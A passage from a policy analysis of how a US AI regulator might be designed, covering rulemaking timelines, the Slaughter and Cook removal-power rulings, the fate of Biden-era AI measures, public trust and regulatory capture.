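| **Rule takes effect** | **Day 1,259** | **Day 547** |
| **Court rules, a year after publication** | **Day 1,564** | **Day 912** |

If the agency started on 1 January 2027, the ordinary rule would take effect in June 2030 and the court would rule in April 2031. Staff would still be answering comments when the next president took office in January 2029, and the new administration could drop the proposal without repealing anything. The interim final rule would take effect in July 2028, before the election.

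OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about two months later. At that pace, one company could release about 20 new versions before the ordinary rule took effect, and nine before the interim one. The testing requirement would still apply to new models, but the required tests might already be out of date.

Drafting the rule and answering comments take up 985 of the 1,259 days, or 78%. The two White House reviews take about 10%. In an emergency, staff might finish a draft in 90 days instead of 470, and an interim final rule could then take effect on day 167. Congress could also shorten the court stage. The Congressional Research Service's *Expediting Cases and Setting Deadlines for Court Actions* cites a law that gives judges 180 days to decide certain appeals involving the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

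Replacing a commission with a single administrator would save much less time. The Federal Communications Commission took 49 days to vote on its draft about political ads. Two votes at that speed would add 98 days, or about 8%, to the time an ordinary rule takes. This estimate holds only if the commission has a quorum and a majority in favour of the rule. Either kind of agency may never begin the 470 days of drafting if its leaders do not want the rule.

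## Can a US agency still be independent of the president?

Congress can no longer protect the leaders of most regulatory agencies from dismissal by the president. The Supreme Court decided this on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, and the ruling would almost certainly apply to an AI regulator that could write rules and fine companies. On the same day the Court let the Federal Reserve keep its protection, for reasons that would be hard to extend to AI.

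### How the law changed

The Constitution sets out how presidents appoint officials but, apart from impeachment, not how they can be removed. In 1926 the Supreme Court ruled in *Myers v. United States* that President Wilson could dismiss a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, even though a law required that consent.

Nine years later the Court limited that ruling in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), two years into a seven-year term, without giving any of the reasons the law allowed. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously for the executor. It reasoned that the FTC worked partly like a legislature and partly like a court and exercised none of the president's executive power, so Congress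 could restrict the president's power to dismiss its members. Congress later created many more commissions on the same model.

The Court later began to narrow this exception. In *Seila Law* (2020), it struck down the removal protection of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director, and in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), it did the same for the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Both rulings left *Humphrey's Executor* in place, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Chief Justice Roberts suggested in 2020 that Congress could solve the bureau's problem by turning it into a commission, but an opinion he wrote six years later closed off that option.

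President Trump nominated Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, to the FTC in 2018. He dismissed her in March 2025 without accusing her of misconduct, writing only that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A federal judge followed *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) and ordered the government to reinstate her, but the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president and overturned that precedent.

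In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Roberts argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must ensure that the laws are carried out. One person cannot do all that work, so officials do it on the president's behalf. In Roberts's view, presidents can answer for those officials only if they can dismiss the ones they no longer trust. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases against companies and sues them in federal court. Roberts considered all of this executive work, so he concluded that the president must be able to dismiss the FTC's members.

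Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, replied that the Constitution contains no such rule. Britain's Parliament had often limited the Crown's power to dismiss officials, and Alexander Hamilton had written before the Constitution took effect that removing an official would need the Senate's consent. Since 1887, Congress and more than a dozen presidents had set up commissions whose members were protected from removal. Sotomayor thought the Court should have left such a disputed choice to Congress and the president.

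Much of the disagreement is about a debate in 1789, when Congress created the first government departments. Both sides accept that Congress recognised a presidential power to dismiss officials. Sotomayor thinks Congress never decided whether a law could limit this power. Roberts thinks Congress treated the power as part of the president's office, which would mean no later law could limit it.

The Court ruled only on the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service concludes that Congress can probably no longer protect the members of any commission with similar powers. The effect on lower-ranking officials is less clear. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's exceptionally broad language could give the president direct control over nearly all federal employees. At an AI agency, those employees would include the people who test models.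 A president who could dismiss them might get a more convenient test result without replacing the agency's head.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

In August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038. No president had tried this before in the central bank's 111-year history. The head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whom the president has been able to dismiss freely since *Collins*, had accused Cook of mortgage fraud. Trump cited the accusation as the "cause" that the Federal Reserve Act requires for dismissing a governor.

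In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let Cook stay in office while her case continues. Roberts, again writing for the majority, ruled that the president should have explained the evidence to her and given her a way to reply and a deadline. A social media post demanding her resignation was not enough. Roberts did not fully define "cause", but wrote that it depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's work. Trump may try again to remove her with a proper procedure, and Cook could then ask a court to review the decision.

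The majority also ruled that the Federal Reserve's protection is constitutional, mainly because of the institution's history. In 1791 Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States, whose directors answered to private shareholders, not the president. Hamilton had warned that even a suspicion of political control would damage confidence in the bank. Roberts treated the Federal Reserve as a successor to that bank and the Second Bank, which followed in 1816. The government had not challenged the protection, and Justice Kavanaugh argued that leaving its status in doubt could cause turmoil in the world economy.

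This exception is hard to reconcile with *Slaughter*, because the Federal Reserve can also fine private companies up to $1 million a day. Justice Barrett, who sided with the president in both cases, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Justice Sotomayor agreed that the Federal Reserve should keep its protection but asked why only monetary policy deserved it.

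The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court may look for similar precedents from the country's founding before it protects anyone else. An AI regulator would struggle to find one. Congress could not safely give the job of regulating AI to the Federal Reserve either, because Roberts wrote in a footnote that the Court was not endorsing new regulatory powers for the central bank that have little to do with monetary policy.

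### Should the president control an AI regulator?

Presidential control gives voters someone to hold responsible. Suppose an AI agency allows the release of a model that criminals later use to shut down hospitals. Voters can blame the president for keeping the agency's leaders if the president has the power to dismiss them, but if the law protects those leaders, the president can blame commissioners who never face an election. Caruso (2026) argues in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* that protected officials could set policy and bring cases affecting millions of people without any meaningful check.

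Roberts also argued that commissions had never been free of politics, because Congress gained influence over them when the president lost it. He supported this by quoting a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices. Protected commissioners were not always neutral experts either. Justice Gorsuch pointed out that Humphrey was a former congressman with close ties to lumber companies that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation.

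But elections are a weak check on a single decision about AI. Voters choose a president every four years on many issues at once, and a second-term president cannot run again.

Supporters of independence worry that a president could use agencies to favour some companies and punish others. Gorsuch describes this danger, although he voted with the majority. A company that has fallen out with the White House might escape an investigation by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), only for the FTC to ban one of its business practices. Gorsuch also mentions the FCC's chairman, who objected to a late-night comedian's remarks in September 2025 and warned broadcasters that there would be more work for the agency if they did not act. AI developers would be particularly exposed because so few companies work at the frontier that a president could help one considerably just by delaying its main rival.

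Independence may also help officials make unpopular decisions whose benefits come later. In *Cook*, Justice Jackson made this argument about monetary policy, where politicians are tempted to prefer quick growth to stable prices. An AI regulator would face a similar temptation, because delaying a popular model annoys customers and investors immediately, while nobody sees the accident that the delay prevented. The law firm Gibson Dunn writes in *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) that agencies' policies may now change more from one president to the next.

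Devins and Lewis found that removal protection did not keep presidents from controlling agencies in practice. Sotomayor herself notes that the FTC's priorities changed under each recent president. The warning to broadcasters came nine months before the *Slaughter* ruling, though Trump was already dismissing commissioners by then. Removal protection did keep some opponents of the president in office. Public Knowledge's *Why the Minority Party Matters for Independent Agencies* argues that such opponents influence an agency even when the majority outvotes them.

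The president has a good claim to decide how much AI risk the country should accept, because that is a political choice. The case for an agency's independence is much stronger when it is judging whether a particular model passed its safety tests, which is a question of fact.

### What Congress can still use

Suppose Congress creates an AI agency that can fine developers and order them to withdraw a dangerous model. A president might want the agency to leave a friendly company alone, or to punish one that had criticised the government. The table gives estimates of how much each remaining tool would restrain the president in each case.

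| Tool | Sparing a friendly company | Punishing a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Very little | Very little |
| Senate confirmation | Little | Some |
| Required qualifications | Little | Little |
| Party limits alone | Very little | Little |
| A quorum or a high voting threshold | None | A lot |
| Separate funding | Very little | Very little |
| Published reasons and court review | Some | A lot |
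| A public promise by the president | Depends on the president | Depends on the president |

A fixed term only limits how long an official can serve. As Roberts pointed out in *Cook*, the official can lose the job at any time before the term ends unless the law also protects them from dismissal.

Senate confirmation is more useful, especially for a commission, which usually cannot have acting members. If the commissioners refuse to punish a company, the president can dismiss them immediately but may have to wait months for the Senate to confirm replacements. At an agency with a single head, an acting head could sign the order punishing the company within days.

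Congress can also require appointees to have certain qualifications, such as experience in computer security. This makes it harder to appoint an unqualified loyalist, but a president can usually find a qualified person who agrees with the White House. A president may also ignore the requirement. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, describes a dispute over President Trump's appointment of unqualified people to two federal commissions on art and planning.

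Party limits remain in force, because the Court did not rule on them in *Slaughter*. The Partnership for Public Service found them at 23 of 33 full-time boards and commissions. A president can legally avoid them by leaving seats empty, since the limits cap one party's seats but do not require anyone to fill the others. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the White House press secretary answered "No" when asked whether Trump would appoint Democrats to commissions. Nearly 40% of the boards with party limits now have no Democratic members.

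Party limits may also be invalid. Bernard Sharfman and Nick Morgan think the Supreme Court would very probably reject the one at the SEC. A reply on Notice & Comment argues that they confuse the power to appoint officials with the power to remove them. That is a good objection, because the Constitution expressly gives the Senate a share in appointments but not in dismissals. Even a valid limit could be hard to enforce. Another post on Notice & Comment explains that if the president appointed, and the Senate confirmed, too many members of one party, it would be difficult to find anyone who had suffered the personal injury needed to sue.

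The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority vote. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes to issue an order, three allies of the president could not punish a company on their own. If the president dismissed the other two members, the commission could not issue any orders. But that would suit a president who wanted the commission to leave a friendly company alone. The high threshold would also give the commission the same problems with deadlock and vacancies that the Federal Election Commission has.

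Separate funding protects an agency from Congress more than from the president. It weakens the White House budget office's influence, but the president can still dismiss the officials who spend the money. Trump's acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau halted much of the agency's work even though its funding comes from the Federal Reserve.

Published reasons and court review offer better protection against reprisals. Congress could require an AI agency to publish its test results and explain every order, and a company could ask a court to cancel an order that the evidence did not support. These protections can work even when the president fully controls the agency. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the department's stated reason seemed contrived.

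Courts can do much less when an agency chooses not to act. Roberts repeated in *Slaughter* that the executive branch decides which violations to pursue and how aggressively. Congress could get around this by requiring developers to get a licence from the agency before releasing a frontier model. The agency would then have to make a formal decision to help a friendly company, and a court could review that decision if someone had the right to sue. The president could still punish a critic by having the agency ignore its application, so the law would also need a deadline for decisions.

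Congress can limit what a president could do with control of an agency by giving the agency less power. Gorsuch warns that powers are hard to take back, because a president who wants to keep them can veto the bill. With a new AI agency, Congress could avoid this problem by having the broadest powers expire after five years unless it renewed them. It could also limit the president's power to fire the agency's leaders, and specify that certain powers end if a court strikes down that limit. Otherwise, a court might strike it down and leave the president in control of an agency that still has those powers.

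Sunstein, who thinks Congress probably cannot make an AI commission independent, suggests that the president could publicly promise to dismiss its members only for cause. Nobody could enforce the promise in court, but custom has protected officials before. Gorsuch notes that the SEC's statute contains no removal protection, yet its members were independent in practice for decades. The Federal Election Commission's statute has none either, and custom did not stop Trump from dismissing Ellen Weintraub in 2025. A promise would make a dismissal more embarrassing for the president who made it, but would not bind the next president.

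*Slaughter* also leaves room for an independent body that has no executive power. Roberts accepted that Congress may create agencies to help with its own work, and contrasted the power to sue with the power to investigate and provide information. Congress might be able to protect the leaders of an office from removal by the president if the office tested AI models and reported the results to Congress, much as the Government Accountability Office reports on federal agencies. The office could announce that a model had failed its tests, but only an agency under the president's control could order the developer to withdraw it.

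## Which rules survive a change of government, and which does the public accept?

President Trump revoked the main US AI policy on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Over the next five months, his appointees abandoned a rule on AI chip exports, gave the government's AI testing body a new mission and withdrew a proposal on AI in finance. Several other AI measures from the Biden years survived, including two from agencies with a single head.

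### An executive order and an export rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It included provisions for developers to share information about the safety of their models with the government, according to The Conference Board, a business research group. Trump revoked it 448 days later, as one of 78 orders and memoranda cancelled by *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (The White House, 2025). He also told White House officials to review what agencies had done under those orders and undo it where appropriate, so the agencies' actions did not all end that day.

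Executive orders can last much longer. Biden's order amended a 2015 order in which President Obama declared a national emergency over cyberattacks so that the government could freeze hackers' property. Such an emergency ends unless the president renews it every year, and this one was still in effect in March 2025, after the presidency had changed parties three times. Presidents of both parties wanted to be able to punish hackers, but they disagreed about Biden's approach to AI.

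Part of that approach returned in a weaker form in June 2026, when Trump signed an order inviting frontier developers to give the government access to their most capable models before wider release. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, notes that the scheme is voluntary and that the order rules out compulsory licensing. Policy made by one person can change within days, even under the same government. Trump had cancelled the signing of a nearly identical draft in late May, and the final version cut the period of early access from 90 days to 30.

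The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), led by a single under secretary, published the export rule on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. The rule required licences to export advanced AI chips and the weights of the most advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can copy the model. It was an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, but companies had until 15 May to comply.

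Two days before that deadline, BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the requirements would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners. Companies and allied governments had also protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

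Repealing the rule took much longer. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it 15 days later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). BIS repealed most of the old rule on 19 November 2026, 555 days after it had stopped enforcing it. During that time, exporters could ignore the rule but could not be certain that a later government would overlook their violations.

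The new rule is stricter than the old one in some ways. BIS dropped the controls on model weights but kept the worldwide reach of an existing control on foreign-made chips. It added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned companies. It also added them for chips in data centres that provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text. The head of BIS therefore seems to have had limited control over the rule, even though only BIS could legally issue it.

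### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. The institute was housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and no statute created it. In February 2025 neither the institute nor NIST had a permanent head, and Fortune (2025) covered reports of dismissals at NIST.

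On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes a centre that makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Lutnick also gave it two jobs with a different purpose: assessing rival countries' AI and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie says the institute's core work survived because both parties supported it.

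The centre has had trouble doing that work since then. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead it. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department replaced Burns with Chris Fall before Burns had finished joining. Fall, who according to MeriTalk was an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, resigned three months later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the department planned to name a new director within weeks, but in November the head of NIST was still leading the centre as well as NIST.

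CAISI has also lost some of its role to security agencies. In his June 2026 order, Trump gave the classified testing of models' hacking ability to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. Later that month, after reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results, Republican Senator Ted Budd released a letter asking the White House to let it publish again (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He pointed to the security flaws CAISI had found in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

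ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the centre had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and was still not publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

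The body therefore survived a change of government, but its independence and its published results did not. A House committee voted unanimously in June 2026 to write it into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported, but despite goodwill in both parties it had neither a stable director nor a larger budget.

### Net neutrality and the SEC's proposal

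Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, or charging them for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has changed its policy on them three times since 2015, each time by a 3–2 party-line vote. Democrats adopted strong rules in February 2015, Republicans repealed them in December 2017, and Democrats restored them in April 2024.

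The dispute depends on whether broadband is a "telecommunications service", which the FCC may regulate much like the telephone network, or an "information service", over which it has far less power. Congress wrote both definitions in 1996, when most people who used the internet dialled in by telephone. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, a federal appeals court accepted the FCC's classification of broadband as a telecommunications service in 2016, then largely accepted the opposite classification in 2019. After the Supreme Court ended *Chevron*, another appeals court suspended the FCC's 2024 rules before they took effect. On 2 January 2025 it struck them down, deciding for itself that broadband is an information service. A future Democratic majority at the FCC could not vote the rules back in unless the Supreme Court or Congress changed that classification.

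In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) voted 3–2 to propose that brokers and investment advisers eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in software that predicts or steers customers' behaviour. One such conflict arises when a trading app pushes people to trade more often because the broker earns money from every trade. Critics complained that the definition of such software was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet. On 12 June 2025 the SEC, by then under Republican control, withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. It did not need to take comments first, because the proposal had never become a final rule and so created no duties for anyone.

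The table measures how long each measure lasted after a president from the other party took office.

| Measure | Who adopted it | What happened to it | Days after the new president took office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order on AI | The president | Trump revoked it | 0 |
| AI chip export rule | An agency with one head | BIS stopped enforcing it | 113 |
| AI Safety Institute's original mission | The Commerce Department | Lutnick replaced it | 134 |
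| SEC proposal on predictive software | A majority commission, 3–2 | The SEC withdrew it | 143 |
| 2015 net neutrality rules | A majority commission, 3–2 | The FCC repealed them | 328 |
| 2017 repeal of net neutrality | A majority commission, 3–2 | The FCC reversed it | 1,191 |

A commission's finished rules lasted longest, mostly because changing them took a majority and months of procedure. Respect for the earlier decision had little to do with it. In 2017 Republicans had a majority at the FCC from the start, but they still needed 11 months to propose a repeal, take comments and vote. President Biden's FCC was tied 2–2 for 32 months, then restored the rules within seven months of gaining a third Democrat.

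### How Congress can cancel a new rule

Congress can also overturn a rule directly. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to both houses and to the Government Accountability Office before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a fast procedure to pass a resolution rejecting the rule. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution, so a simple majority is enough. If the president signs it, the rule is void and the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

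Presidents rarely agree to cancel their own agencies' rules, so the Congressional Review Act matters most just after the White House changes parties. If an agency finishes a rule in roughly the last 60 working days of a congressional session, the next Congress gets a new chance to reject it. In recent election years, that period has begun between May and August.

A rule made by a commission has no extra protection from a change of government. In October 2016 the FCC voted 3–2 to make internet providers ask customers before sharing their browsing history. Congress rejected the rule with Republican votes, and Trump signed the resolution in April 2017. Because the rejection also barred similar rules, the FCC could not restore this one when Democrats regained their majority there, although it did restore the net neutrality rules.

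This is a serious risk for an AI regulator that has to act quickly. In the earlier timeline, the interim final rule on cyberattack testing would take effect in July 2028, possibly late enough for a new Congress to reject it in 2029. If Congress did so, the agency might be unable to require similar tests for a long time, even under a president who wanted them.

The Act also applies to some decisions to stop enforcing a rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) about the press release that abandoned the chip export rule. GAO decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the instruction not to enforce was itself a rule, because it changed the obligations of every company covered. BIS should therefore have sent it to Congress, but according to the law firm Pillsbury it had not. GAO's decision did not bring the export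 rule back. Congress could have voted to reject the press release, but the resolution would have needed either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Why some rules last

An agency's form explains less about which rules survive than the table suggests, because several measures from agencies led by one person have lasted. The road-safety agency's crash-reporting order and the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on updating medical AI both survived the 2025 change of president in revised form. The FCC's ruling on AI voices in phone calls also survived.

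Procedural requirements only partly protect a rule from a change of government. To repeal a binding rule, an agency normally has to follow the same steps it took to make it, and must explain to a court why it changed course. So BIS could not repeal the chip rule with a press release, but it could use one to stop enforcing the rule, which had almost the same practical effect for exporters. Procedure protects a rule best when someone other than the agency can enforce it. For example, robocall law lets people who receive illegal calls sue the caller, so the FCC could not end callers' obligations by not enforcing them.

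A clear statute seems to matter more. Congress had expressly allowed the road-safety agency to demand reports, written the plans for medical AI into law in 2022, and covered any "artificial" voice in a 1991 law. By contrast, the FCC built its net neutrality rules on old definitions that could be read either way. But a clear statute did not save the chip rule, because the broad power over exports that Congress gave Commerce in 2018 also let the department choose a different policy.

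Some of those statutes may have been clear because officials in both parties supported them. Agreement among the public is often not enough without that support. In December 2017 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,077 registered voters a briefing with arguments for and against repealing the net neutrality rules. Afterwards 83% opposed repeal, including 75% of Republicans. The FCC's three Republican commissioners voted for it two days after the university published the results.

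Companies may also defend a rule once they have paid to comply with it. US power companies had spent about $18 billion on equipment to meet a 2012 limit on mercury and other toxic pollution from power plants. When the first Trump administration reconsidered the limit, the industry's main associations asked the Environmental Protection Agency to leave it in place. The companies wanted to recover the cost from customers, and repeal could have weakened their case for doing so. In 2020 the agency withdrew part of its legal justification for the limit but kept the limit itself.

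The AI cases fit this pattern, though they do not prove it. Carmakers had been reporting crashes for almost four years when the new administration reviewed that order, whereas BIS dropped the chip rule before companies had to comply. An AI regulator could therefore try to start one basic duty early, such as reporting serious incidents, and leave more expensive duties for later. But companies that have spent money on compliance will not always support a rule. If a licence adds months to every release, a developer has a continuing reason to fight it, however much it spent on the first application.

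### What makes people accept a regulator?

People can accept a decision because they trust whoever made it, because they think the process was fair, or because they like the result. Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy. Suppose a regulator delays a popular AI model. Some people will accept the delay because both parties chose the regulator's leaders, others because the regulator published its tests and heard the company's objections, and others only if the tests found a real danger. A company that loses money will probably dislike the result, so its acceptance depends more on the process.

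There is good evidence that fair procedures matter to people who lose. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 about the police and courts. Their willingness to obey the law depended more on whether they thought the authorities treated people fairly than on whether they had won their own cases. But most people never deal with a federal regulator in person, so they may know about its procedures only from the news or politicians.

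A public process can also lose credibility. The FCC received about 22 million comments before it repealed the net neutrality rules in 2017. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies submitted about 8.5 million of them in other people's names, and a 19-year-old student who supported net neutrality used software to submit another 7.7 million under invented names. Current AI models could make fake comments much harder to detect by wording each one differently. An AI regulator would do better to judge the evidence in comments than to treat their number as a measure of public opinion.

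CAISSI's recent history raises doubts about its leadership and process. Critics told the Associated Press that reporting to the White House could lead officials to soften or hide its findings, while others thought the connection might bring it influence and money. The critics' worry is more serious while the centre publishes nothing, because outsiders cannot compare its tests with their own.

### Whom do Americans trust to regulate AI?

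The Pew Research Center asked 3,605 US adults in March 2025 how much they trusted the United States to regulate the use of AI effectively. Forty-four percent trusted it and 47% did not. Fifty-four percent of Republicans trusted it, compared with 36% of Democrats.

An earlier Pew survey, of 5,410 adults in August 2024, included a question specifically about the government. Sixty-two percent had little or no confidence that it would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The two surveys used different questions, so we cannot tell from them whether trust rose in between.

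People agree more about the need for rules than about who should make them. In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. Seventy-two percent said independent experts should test AI systems for safety, more than chose the government or the companies.

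The parties differed by 18 points on trust in the regulator but only nine on the rules. One likely reason is that a Republican was president. Pew has found for decades that Americans trust the federal government more when their own party holds the White House. If trust in an AI regulator follows the same pattern, the people who accept its decisions will change whenever the White House changes parties, even if its rules stay the same.

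None of these surveys asked people to choose between a commission and a single administrator. The answers about independent experts suggest that many people would want someone outside the government to check a model's safety, but they don't show how a product's users would react if those experts blocked it. The surveys were also done before the AI advances of 2026, which may have changed both people's fears and their confidence in the authorities.

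### Do slower, shared decisions last longer?

Supporters of commissions often claim that a decision lasts longer if it is made slowly and with many participants. The cases support the claim about participation more than the claim about speed. The FCC's ruling on AI voices was quick and unanimous, and it has outlasted the majority that issued it. The commissioners spent about seven months on the 2024 net neutrality rules and had millions of earlier comments to draw on, but the rules never took effect.

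However, those rules may last because they are modest and have a clear legal basis, rather than because the parties agreed on them. Officials find it easiest to agree on such measures, which would probably survive anyway. The Federal Election Commission's bipartisan statement on deepfakes is still in force, but it added no new duty, so nobody had much reason to repeal it.

A slow process also gives opponents more time to win an election before the agency finishes. The SEC spent almost two years on its proposal about predictive software without issuing a rule, and the FCC never finalized its plan for AI in political ads. The delays did not make either policy more durable, because neither agency had a final rule in place when its majority changed.

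Requiring more people to agree makes any existing policy harder to change, including a policy of having no rules. The 2–2 tie at Biden's FCC protected the repeal of net neutrality, although the president and half the commissioners opposed the repeal. A similar tie at an AI commission could preserve a sensible testing rule under a hostile president, or an outdated one while developers released several new generations of models.

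## Which designs resist capture, and would an industry-funded AI regulator?

Both multi-member commissions and agencies with a single head have ended up serving the companies they regulated. The Interstate Commerce Commission, with members from both parties, spent decades protecting railways and established trucking firms from new competitors. The Minerals Management Service, which had one director, collected royalties from offshore oil companies and inspected their rigs. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general found that nearly a third of the staff in one of its royalty offices had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies. The government broke up the service in 2010, after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers.

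How a regulator gets its money and information probably matters more for resisting capture than how many people lead it. The AI regulator that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 is a hard case because AI companies would provide most of its funding.

### How companies capture a regulator

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because it can protect them from competition. A few companies with a lot to gain can organise more easily than millions of customers who each lose a little. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline to launch since the board's creation in 1938. The equivalent for AI would be a licence so expensive that only the largest developers could get one.

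Later scholars added the opposite outcome, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. They also worried that people called a regulator captured whenever they disliked its decisions. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), ask anyone alleging capture to show that the public interest required a particular policy, that the regulator moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately sought this shift and plausibly caused it.

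Few accusations meet that standard. If an AI agency dropped a planned test of models' hacking ability a month after a developer complained, the timing alone would prove little. The test might have been useless, or the agency might have had nobody to run it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where a regulator still does some good, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without it. A weakly captured agency is therefore worth repairing rather than abolishing.

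The best-known route to capture is the prospect of a job in industry. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and mostly found that the prospect of private work was associated with tougher enforcement, perhaps because winning hard cases impresses employers. An AI agency that banned its staff from moving to industry could therefore lose some of its most ambitious people.

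The other routes are harder to measure. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts about them in 17 interviews in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States, and the researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The table lists the routes the interviewees mentioned most.

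| Route | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer officials towards some problems and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby through meetings, social events and trade associations | 13 |
| Influence on academics | Fund research or supply the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about their models or release only favourable ones | 9 |
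| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Influence on the media | Shape the coverage that officials and voters see | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about rules that would keep out competitors, a concern that came up in only three interviews. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details because they know them better than anyone in government. The staffer compared arguing with them to debating the armed forces using the armed forces' own statistics.

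The counts show which routes these experts considered important, not how often any route changed a policy. Opinions may also have hardened since 2024. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. Frontier AI meets all three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies as making capture more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know much more than their regulator, and resources concentrated in a few firms.

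### Does it help to have more people in charge?

In theory, a commission is harder for a company to control than an agency with a single administrator, because the company has to win over three people on a five-member commission instead of one. On an evenly split commission like the Federal Election Commission, it needs four of the six members to pass a rule but only three to block one. An even split therefore protects better against a company that wants a favourable rule than against one that wants to block a rule.

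Commissioners from the other party can also expose a deal in a dissent, but a single administrator is easier to blame for one.

Little direct evidence shows which effect is stronger. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate (2003) found that residential electricity prices were lower in US states where voters elected the utility regulators than in states where politicians appointed them. This suggests that how regulators are chosen matters, but Besley and Coate did not compare commissions with single heads.

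In *Insulating Agencies* (2010), the law professor Rachel Barkow argued that debates about capture paid too much attention to whether a president could dismiss an agency's leaders. She identified other features that could offset the industry's advantages, including steady funding, limits on officials working for regulated companies, the power to collect and publish information, and help from other enforcers, such as state governments. She also argued that an agency should avoid conflicting goals. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators had to protect both banks' finances and banks' customers, and they tended to put the banks first.

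Congress can still give an AI agency all of these features after *Trump v. Slaughter*, but it can also take them away in the details of a law. For example, the Consumer Product Safety Commission must usually give a manufacturer 15 days' notice and a chance to object before publishing information about a named product. A similar rule for AI would let a developer argue over the wording of a warning while people kept using the model.

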